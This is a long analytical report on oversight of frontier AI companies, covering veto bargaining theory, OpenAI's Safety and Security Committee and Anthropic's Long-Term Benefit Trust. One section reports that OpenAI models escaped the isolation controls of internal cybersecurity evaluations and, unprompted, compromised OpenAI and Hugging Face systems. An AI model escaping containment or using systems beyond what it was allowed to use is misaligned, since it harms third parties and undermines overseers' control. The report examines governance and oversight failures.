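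A board's threat to dismiss the chief executive is weaker if staff and investors might leave in response. Suppose a board estimates that its company is worth 100 points to its mission (the numbers here are invented). Management is planning a launch that the board expects to do 20 points of harm, and the board can stop it only by dismissing the chief executive. If the staff and investors stay, the dismissal prevents 20 points of harm. If they leave, the board loses the 100 points and prevents no harm, because the same people continue the project elsewhere.

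With an even chance of a mass departure, dismissal prevents an average loss of 10 points (half of 20) and causes an average loss of 50 (half of 100), so the board does 40 points better by letting the launch go ahead. Dismissal is worthwhile only if the chance of a mass departure is below one in six. Management can make the same calculation and see that, at even odds, the board will tolerate any launch with an expected harm of less than 100 points, the value of the whole company.

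A smaller power can be more useful. If the board could instead delay the launch for further testing, and this removed half the harm with only a 2% risk of a mass departure, the board would come out nearly 8 points ahead by ordering the delay. Management would then have good reason to believe that it would do so. Managers may therefore take a right to delay more seriously than a right to dismiss the chief executive, which looks stronger on paper.

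The board has to guess how likely people are to leave, and staff who oppose its decision have an incentive to exaggerate that likelihood. A board that faces many similar decisions might therefore accept a loss once, to show that it will act. Aghion and Tirole describe how a patient superior can build a reputation for overruling subordinates only when it matters. A board cannot build that reputation if using its power even once might destroy the company.

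### Oversight for the sake of appearances

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt offices and procedures because the law, public opinion and important backers expect a proper organisation to have them. In one of their examples, safety became a public issue with its own professions and programmes, and organisations added these to their structures. Such additions make an organisation look legitimate, which helps it attract money and support whether or not its work improves. The economic models, by contrast, assume that the overseer is there to make better decisions.

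Rules adopted for this reason can conflict with what the daily work requires, so organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Goals become vague, inspection becomes ceremonial, and nobody looks closely at results. Their examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement. Decoupling does not require a plot, because people inside and outside the organisation assume in good faith that the structure works and overlook signs that it does not.

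Decoupling is most likely when outsiders find it hard to judge what an organisation produces. An AI company's safety work seems more prone to it than its product work, because customers can soon tell whether a chatbot is useful but can hardly tell whether its maker has prevented a rare disaster. The 1977 article is a theoretical argument with illustrations, though, and does not measure how common decoupling is.

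The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied similar ideas to American civil rights law. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast guide to her work, her 1992 article traced how employers responded to a law that banned discrimination without clearly defining it, regulated procedures, and was weakly enforced. Employers created new offices and positions, and a response that survived legal challenge was likely to spread to other employers. In a 1999 article, Edelman and two co-authors found that courts could come to accept a grievance procedure as evidence of reasonable effort even if it did little to reduce discrimination, though other courts still held the employer liable.

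In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) identified the lack of clear outcome measures as another condition that favours symbolic compliance. She argued that the resulting policies were often largely symbolic and left long-standing patterns of discrimination in place. AI safety also lacks agreed outcome measures. When a company promises that its board will oversee serious risks, it is hard to say what result, short of an accident, would show that the board had failed.

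AI companies have been slower to copy one another than this theory might suggest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI providers and found board-level oversight of risk at only three. The other nine scored 10% or less, and in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. If board oversight were an easy way to look responsible, we would expect more companies to include it in their frameworks. The scores reflect what the frameworks promise, so even a company with a purely ceremonial committee could score well.

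Giving a body more resources would help show whether it is uninformed or merely symbolic. In the economic model, a committee with more staff decides more cases itself. A symbolic (decoupled) committee with more staff would write longer reports, but launches would continue as before. It could still become a working committee later, because it keeps its legal powers and new members may use them.

### Influence without a veto

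A safety committee that has never blocked a launch may still have influence. Cameron and McCarty (2004) explain why in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*. They mainly discuss the American president's veto over legislation, but they say the same reasoning applies when a subordinate presents a proposal to a superior. One side makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or keeps things as they are. If each side knows exactly what the other wants, the first side never makes an offer that would be vetoed, so the power to veto changes the outcome without being used.

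Suppose the possible releases of a model run from 0, no release, to 10, immediate release to everyone with few safeguards. Management wants 10, and the committee's ideal is 4. The committee can veto a release, but it will accept any proposal it likes at least as much as no release. Since 0 is four points from its ideal, it will accept anything up to 8, which is also four points away. Management proposes 8 and the committee approves. An outsider sees only the approval, but management would have chosen 10 if the committee had no veto.

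Management still does well because it writes the proposal. The committee gets a release that it likes no better than no release. It could do better if it also had the right to propose its own conditions. The veto also makes no difference when the two sides' preferences are close enough. For example, if the committee's ideal were 6, it would accept 10.

Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* reports that US presidents vetoed only about 2% of enactments between 1945 and 1992. When different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, the rate was as high as 20% for very important laws, and presidents also threatened vetoes very often. These threats seem to have been very effective at winning concessions.

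But a president can read a bill before deciding, and Congress cannot easily remove a president for vetoing it. A safety committee may not know what a model can do, and may be afraid of what will happen if it refuses. Both problems give management less reason to compromise. In the example, suppose a release at 10 is worth 10 points to management, a release at 8 is worth 8, and no release is worth nothing. Management can offer 8 and be sure of approval, or propose 10 and hope that the committee misses the problem or lets it pass. Proposing 10 has the higher expected value for management if the chance of a block is below 20%.

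Suppose the committee would spot the problem 60% of the time and dare to block the launch in half of those cases. The chance of a block is then 30%, so proposing 10 is worth 7 points on average, and management offers 8 instead. If the committee would spot the problem only 20% of the time, the chance of a block falls to 10%. Proposing 10 is then worth 9 points on average, so management asks for everything it wants. Managers will not try to anticipate objections from a committee that rarely spots problems or rarely dares to object.

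A veto also gives a body less influence if someone can override it. In the legislative models, Congress can pass a bill over the president's objection if enough members support it. Similarly, if a full board can take back its committee's powers, management needs to satisfy only the board.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Cameron points out that the overall effect of the president's veto is hard to measure because every president has had one. AI companies vary a little more, since some have bodies that others lack and companies sometimes change their rules. Comparing one company before and after a rule change is more convincing than comparing it with other companies, because companies differ in many other ways.

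| Evidence | If the body has little influence | If managers anticipate its objections |
|---|---|---|
| Successive drafts of launch plans | Drafts do not change in response to its likely views | Drafts change before the formal decision, and staff give the body as a reason |
| A change of members | Proposals stay much the same | Proposals move towards the new members' views |
| Launches that members are known to oppose | These often go ahead | These are rare |
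| Contact before a decision | Members hear about the plan at the end | Product teams ask for members' views early |
| Similar decisions that do not need its approval | Management takes about the same risks | Management takes greater risks |

Several of these tests follow from the models. Cameron and McCarty predict that laws the president opposes will pass less often when he has a veto. Aghion and Tirole suggest finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek, since they tend to seek the favour of those with real authority. They also suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, adjusting for proposals that subordinates withheld because they expected a refusal.

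Drafts are probably the best evidence of the committee's influence, because they can show that a plan changed and why. A change of members is also useful, especially if members leave for reasons unrelated to any launch. Launches that both the committee and management supported are almost useless as evidence, because nobody can tell whose wishes decided the matter.

A long record without vetoes is still some evidence that an oversight body is weak. Vetoes disappear completely only when each side knows exactly what the other will accept, and people in a company rarely know each other's limits that well. If a committee has considered dozens of contested launches and has never blocked, delayed or changed one, it probably has little influence.

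A few blocked launches can make an oversight body look more powerful than it is. In 1947 President Truman vetoed both a bill for the relief of one boy's guardian and the Taft-Hartley Act, one of the most important labour laws of the century. A simple count gives the two vetoes equal weight, although Congress overrode the Taft-Hartley veto. Similarly, a committee that once delayed a minor feature has not shown that it could stop a flagship model.

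Early drafts of launch proposals seldom become public unless they are released in a lawsuit. But a company that wanted to show that its committee had influence could publish a short account of how each major launch changed between the first proposal and the approved version.

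## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Most of what outsiders know about how OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) uses its powers comes from a lawsuit, Musk v. Altman. The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Two years earlier, the SSC could only make recommendations, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it was reviewing.

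### From advisory panel to oversight committee

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, six months after Altman's reinstatement and soon after the company began training its next major model. OpenAI (2024) named four directors as members: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Counting Altman, six of the nine original members worked for the company. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, became the tenth member when he joined the board in June.

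The committee's job was to advise the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. It had little independence and could not make decisions. But it was well placed to know what was happening because its members included the heads of several safety teams. OpenAI also promised it outside advisers, including former cybersecurity officials.

Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined while Altman was still a member, according to OpenAI's announcement of his appointment. OpenAI reported in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the board made the SSC an "independent Board oversight committee" that September, after the review. Kolter was its chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were the other members. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that Altman had left.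 Taylor and the five employees were not listed as members either.

The new committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", so it is unclear whether the committee could order a delay alone. The committee had lost the members with first-hand knowledge of the company's safety work and now relied on briefings from company leaders, regular technical reports and contact with the safety teams.

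| | May 2024 | September 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor, chair of OpenAI's board | Zico Kolter | Zico Kolter, who may not be a director of the commercial company |
| Other members | Three directors, including Altman, and five employees | Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman | Three others at first; Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| Power | Make recommendations | Delay a release, along with the full board | Require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds allow it |
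| Basis | Board decision | Written consent of the board | The same consent, a contract and the restructuring agreements |

### What the restructuring agreements provide

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, had a say because their offices supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after pressure from both. It then made similar commitments to each state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fullest published list of these commitments.

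Under the memorandum, only the board of the OpenAI Foundation can appoint the commercial company's directors, but both the foundation and the shareholders can remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that opposed the original plan, explains that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months. If votes follow shareholdings and the foundation votes its 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the other votes would have to support the removal for it to pass. The foundation would also choose the replacement.

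The agreements also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' profits, which the directors of an ordinary PBC would balance against other interests. This duty applies to both the SSC's members and the directors of the commercial company.

OpenAI has not published how it decides which issues count as safety and security, so a decision that it classed as commercial would fall outside this duty. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the duty did not explicitly cover other areas where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The mission is also broad enough to support a fast release. Directors may not argue that a launch will please investors, but they can argue that people will benefit from the model, or that OpenAI needs the revenue to carry out its mission.

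The SSC itself has strong formal power. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model has met the risk thresholds that would otherwise allow its release. OpenAI's managers write those thresholds, which cover only certain dangerous capabilities, so the committee can act on risks that the thresholds leave out. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's work covered the whole range of safety and security issues, not just "existential concerns" (Fortune, 2025). A chatbot that damaged people's mental health would be one example.

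The memorandum also required the foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The attorney general receives a copy, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board's written consent of 15 September 2024, which defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore do not know which actions need approval, how early management must ask for it, or whether the full foundation board can overrule the committee. The memorandum describes the approval right as consistent with earlier practice, but that practice is not public either.

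Kolter has better information rights than most board observers. As SSC chair, he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The company must send him everything it regularly sends its directors, along with anything else it sends them about safety and security. This gives him about the same information as the directors, but it helps only if management keeps them informed. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that management had not done so. The memorandum sets no deadline for telling Kolter about a failed test or a security incident, although the unpublished contract might.

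The foundation can also demand staff, technology and other support from the company without paying for them. If the two cannot agree on what the foundation reasonably needs, its board decides. Another term required that, within a year, at least one foundation director besides Kolter not sit on the company's board.

The memorandum ends only if both OpenAI and California's attorney general agree in writing, and a San Francisco court hears any disputes. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before it makes a material change to the SSC's authority. The foundation's control of the company, however, depends on a special class of shares, Class N, which its own board can give up.

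### Two boards with mostly the same people

In early September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found that all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Paul Christiano's appointment that month raised the total to eleven, nine of whom sat on both boards. If the September 2024 members of the SSC are all still serving, three of its five members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, are also directors of the company they oversee.

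The overlap weakens the foundation's power to remove company directors more than its other powers. If the company's board approved a reckless launch, most of the foundation directors responsible for punishing it would have to remove themselves. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the foundation's control would mean very little if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen went further and called that control "illusory". He saw no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Kolter's later testimony about delays is some evidence against his view.

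OpenAI's arrangement is partly defensible because directors who sit on both boards have the same legal duty on each when they deal with safety issues, so their duties do not conflict. They also know far more about the business than outsiders would. But the same people decide whether a question is about safety, and on all other matters they remain responsible for the company's commercial success. The agreements require shared directors to take annual training on their two sets of duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides together with outside lawyers.

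According to Not For Private Gain, six of OpenAI's ten directors have commercial links to the company or its market.

| Director | Tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI; investments in its partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
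| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. A customer's chief executive has mixed incentives. His business would suffer if an OpenAI model proved unsafe, but it might also suffer from a long delay or a bad relationship with OpenAI. D'Angelo's ties matter most here because he was one of the four directors on the September 2024 committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreements' first year, reports that D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hold personal equity in Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after it made the agreements.

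None of this automatically breaks the agreements. They require most of the company's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the company's board decides which of its own members are independent. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board easily meets this requirement if it considers only employment.

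The foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. Its stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and it will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain fears that the prospect of these extra shares could bias the SSC towards releasing models quickly. Kolter and Christiano do not sit on the company's board, but they help run the foundation, which gains as OpenAI's value rises. Their duty to consider only the mission forbids them to weigh that gain in a safety decision, but nobody outside can check whether they do.

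### Paul Christiano's appointment

The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Christiano would join its board and the SSC. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and was working for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the foundation and the company, but according to the foundation's announcement, he would be only an observer on the company's board.

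The announcement also says that Christiano will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his role as a government adviser. This prevents an OpenAI director from judging OpenAI or its competitors on the government's behalf, but it does not restrict what he can do on the SSC.

Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second foundation-only director about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this "the bare minimum" and suggests it was a public relations move, because OpenAI was facing an outcry over safety. The timing fits that explanation, but OpenAI had to appoint someone by late October anyway and could have chosen a less critical director. *Not For Private Gain* had called in 2025 for a new director with expertise in the foundation's safety responsibilities, and Christiano has that expertise.

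In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, figures he called subjective. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his presence on the committee proves little until it leads to changes that outsiders can verify.

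### Two formal delays

Kolter gave the best evidence that the SSC has real authority. According to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, he said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many others, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

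Kolter's testimony about an active nonprofit committee helped OpenAI's case, since Musk was accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and Kolter was describing his own work. But he was under oath, and he made a specific claim that company records could contradict. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, or whether it did so before or after the restructuring.

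The informal delays may be better evidence of the committee's influence than the formal ones. If they happened as Kolter described, the committee sees at least some models early enough to ask questions, and staff wait for its approval before releasing them. The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Management may accept the committee's judgment, or the committee may ask only for delays that management can easily tolerate. A case in which the committee blocked a release that Altman badly wanted would distinguish between these explanations, but none is publicly known.

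The committee's technical resources are also uncertain. Its known members all work part-time as directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly for grant-making and general operations, and still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a grant-making organisation and testified that the commercial company is "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety".

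Taylor's answer suggests that the SSC depends on the company's own experts, even though Kolter and Christiano can read a technical report critically. It does not show that he had forgotten the SSC, because he was asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers. The foundation has a contractual right to more help and the final say on how much it reasonably needs. If the SSC lacks staff, the foundation's board may not have asked for them.

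### Before and after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

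OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the evaluations or raise the alarm. Not For Private Gain's reconstruction of events draws largely on OpenAI's disclosures. It begins in May, when one team noticed warning signs but did not understand their importance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". After an interruption in early July, the company resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about these events or about earlier failures to contain models.

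There are at least three possible explanations for the committee's apparent absence. Staff may not have told it about the tests, which would suggest weak information rights. It may have known and decided not to act, which would suggest poor judgment or a lack of confidence. Or OpenAI may have treated internal tests as outside the committee's normal work. This third explanation is worth considering because the committee's best-known power is to halt a release, and OpenAI was not releasing these models. The committee's mandate covers developing models as well as deploying them, so it could reasonably have reviewed how OpenAI tested them. But the published terms do not show that anyone needed its approval before a risky experiment.

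After the incident, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. In August the company announced new safeguards and slowed some model training. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The SSC's approval right should cover a decision to release such a model. A detailed account of the committee's part in that decision would be better evidence of its influence than the two delays, which lack details.

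In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The three denied leaking information to the press or going beyond their jobs in dealing with outside groups. The letter gives only their account and does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But a part-time committee needs to hear from employees who disagree with their managers, so even a mistaken belief that speaking up is dangerous would leave it less informed.

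Outside experts might partly fill the gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside. If they can report directly to the SSC, it will have technical information that does not depend on management. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections at each stage of a model's life, including isolated environments during research and close monitoring when staff use a model internally. Those earlier stages matter because the Hugging Face incident happened before any release.

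### Proven breaches and missing information

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain, a coalition that is one of OpenAI's most persistent critics, assessed 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. It rated five as compliant, presumed compliance with eight more, and rated one as partially compliant and another as uncertain. It left two open because their deadlines had not passed. It called the remaining three "potentially noncompliant" but listed no proven breaches.

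The disputed and open commitments that bear most on oversight are as follows.

| Commitment | Critics' finding | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety issues | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the company's charter; records of how directors applied it are not public |
| The company gives the foundation the resources it reasonably needs | Potentially noncompliant | The support agreement is unpublished, and no oversight staff are publicly known |
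| Most company directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Only Altman is an employee; several others have business ties |
| Only independent directors sit on three company committees | Uncertain | OpenAI had not confirmed the membership |
| A second director sits only on the foundation's board | Open in early September | Christiano's appointment met the requirement |
| The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year | Open in early September | No report had appeared by then |

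The most serious charge is that directors may have let profit influence safety decisions. The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence for this, because careful directors who give no thought to profit can still miss a danger or receive bad information. Directors who put profit first could also avoid an incident by luck. Minutes written at the time of each decision would be much better evidence. In 2025, Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require such records from the SSC.

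*OpenAI Report Card* is harsher but concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent". Some of its criticisms go beyond the text of the memorandum. It states that the agreement requires the foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly, but the memorandum requires the company to supply what the foundation reasonably needs and sets no staffing level for the committee. *OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission statement, whereas Not For Private Gain rated as compliant the commitment to keep the nonprofit's mission unchanged.

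OpenAI has answered some of these critics, though often in general terms. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, the company maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2025). The letter came five months before the agreements, so it does not cover complaints about how OpenAI has followed them. The company has also disputed a watchdog's separate claim that it broke California's AI safety law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model.

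In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain called it a weaker version of the company's Preparedness Framework. For instance, the new framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases, while the older one also covers models that staff use internally. OpenAI (2026) had already written that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

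Both accounts can be right. OpenAI can keep following the stricter framework as company policy, while California can fine it only for breaking the narrower one. The SSC could close that gap, since it can demand safeguards that neither framework requires. However, as of early September 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to demand safeguards or stop a release. It left decisions on safeguards to company leaders and gave the SSC only "oversight of these decisions".

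OpenAI could clear up much of this in its first annual mission report. Not For Private Gain expected the report soon after its September assessment, because the restructuring had closed on 28 October 2025. It asked OpenAI to disclose the contract language that defines the SSC's approval right, when and how the committee had used its powers, what staff and money it had, and how it had learned of safety incidents. The memorandum requires only a public report that demonstrates progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the SSC.

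Not For Private Gain also calls for the report to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner. New investors could press for a structure that gives the foundation less control. The foundation would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to materially weaken its Class N rights, but the memorandum does not let the attorney general veto that decision.

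## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: powers, members and appointments

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove four of the company's seven directors. Trustees who wanted to stop a model release would normally have to act through those directors, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release but does not choose OpenAI's directors. One of the four Anthropic board seats fell vacant in May 2026, and the Trust had still not filled it in early October.

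### How the Trust works

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 founding statement, explains why the company created the Trust. Stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares, which pushes directors towards stockholders' financial interests. Members of the public who might suffer from an AI disaster have no say. Public benefit corporation status allows directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore set out to create "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no money at stake.

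*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), published in October 2023 by the lawyers who designed the Trust for Anthropic, describes it as a "purpose trust". Most trusts hold property for beneficiaries, such as someone's children, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Delaware law allows a purpose trust to pursue an aim instead. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic combine profit with its mission and with the interests of the people its conduct affects. The trust agreement lets the company and groups of long-standing stockholders enforce it, so the people best placed to sue the trustees for neglecting the mission are the company they oversee and its investors.

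The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, elect their own successors and may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The lawyers wanted short terms so that trustees would regularly re-evaluate one another. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does no work, but also one who causes trouble.

The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which has no economic rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, this stock generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. Class T stock has no vote on other stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. The co-founders' Class F stock has 50.1% of the votes on those matters.

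Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the trustees to stay out of day-to-day decisions and ordinary commercial strategy and to concentrate on extreme events. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. But releasing a very capable model can be both a commercial decision and the start of an extreme event, so this division of responsibilities may fail in the most important cases.

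Accounts differ on whether the Trust itself can block decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that it can block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Morley and colleagues mention only a right to advance notice of certain board actions. Both could be right if the Trust blocks decisions by getting its directors to vote against them.

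To delay a planned release that way, the trustees would have to hear about it, decide that it was too dangerous and persuade the directors they had chosen. If those directors disagreed, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could then vote for the delay. The formal step of replacing a director takes little time, but the launch could easily happen before the trustees found someone qualified who would join a board in the middle of a dispute. The Trust therefore seems better suited to a long disagreement about the company's direction than to a sudden one about a single model.

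The threat of removal could still influence directors who are never removed, because they know who can remove them. However, directors chosen by the Trust have the same legal duties as the other directors, and they may well own Anthropic shares, since the ban on a financial stake applies to trustees, not directors.

### From one director to a majority

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Over the next two years, the company redesigned the committee as a trust. Under the 2023 plan, the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

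Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years in any event. The charter set the last step for 24 May 2027 or, if earlier, eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion.

| Director | Main job | On the board | Place in the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Chief executive of the software company Confluent | May 2024 to May 2026 | First seat, planned for 2023 |
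| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Since May 2025 | Second seat |
| Chris Liddell | Former official in the Trump White House | Since February 2026 | Third seat, enough for a majority of the original five |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Since April 2026 | Fourth seat, needed once the board had seven |

The Trust reached its majority 13 months ahead of the calendar date, but probably later than the fundraising test allowed. Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, more than twice the threshold. If its board had made the formal determination by then, the Trust could have chosen a majority from July 2025 at the latest, nine months before it did so. The eight-month period began only with that determination, so the true gap could be longer or shorter.

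The schedule set when the Trust could fill each seat but no deadline for filling it. Defenders of the Trust say that finding the right director is worth a few months, and most people who have served on boards would probably agree. That argument is less convincing for the first seat. Anthropic had planned that election for 2023, but the Trust did not fill the seat until May 2024, and the company was growing fast in the meantime without any director the Trust had chosen.

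*Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan to Board of Directors* records that the Trust chose Narasimhan in April 2026. Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now formed a majority of the board, but it is unclear which directors it was counting. When Liddell joined in February, Anthropic did not mention the Trust playing any part.

Liddell was probably the Trust's choice. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reaches this conclusion by elimination. Common stockholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred stockholders elected one, Yasmin Razavi. But Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust, thought Anthropic was more likely to be counting Daniela Amodei instead. If he is right, the majority the company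 announced included its own president.

### The empty seat

Directors chosen by the Trust held a majority for less than six weeks. Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. His departure left six directors, three of whom the Trust had chosen.

A tie then became possible, and the charter in force in early October gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the power to break it. With all seven seats filled, the Trust's four directors could outvote the other three if they agreed. With one seat empty, the same disagreement would end three against three, and Amodei would decide. The rule applied only while he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote, so it would presumably not have covered a vote on his own dismissal. But a tied motion normally fails, so the Trust's directors might still have needed someone else's support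 to dismiss him.

Kreps's departure also put Anthropic's April announcement out of date, since Trust-appointed directors no longer made up a majority of the board. The S-1 refers to a majority of the board's "authorized members", which includes vacant seats, so that description alone does not show whether the Trust's directors could win a vote by themselves.

The trustees may have had good reasons to wait. For example, a candidate might have needed to sell shares in a competitor first. The Trust could also have ended the deadlock at any time by electing someone, so Dario Amodei could have relied on his casting vote for a decision the board had to make that week, but not in a dispute that lasted months.

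The seat may still be empty. Stokel-Walker reported on the day of the listing that the Trust could appoint four of the seven directors. This confirms the Trust's right but does not show that the Trust had used it. Anthropic's *Announcements* reported no new director between the S-1 filing on 26 October and 10 November, though one could have been appointed later.

It is also uncertain whether the tie-break rule still applies. Anthropic needed a new version of its charter to create the special share classes for its listing, and it could have kept, changed or dropped the rule then. The rule matters much less if the Trust fills the seat, since seven directors who all vote cannot tie.

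### Trustees and the people who chose them

Nine people have served as trustees. Four of them were in office after the latest appointment in October 2026.

| Trustee | Main job when appointed | Term | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | 2023 to December 2023 | To avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
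| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 | Joined the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security | Since June 2025 | |
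| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to August 2026 | Joined Anthropic's management |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 | |

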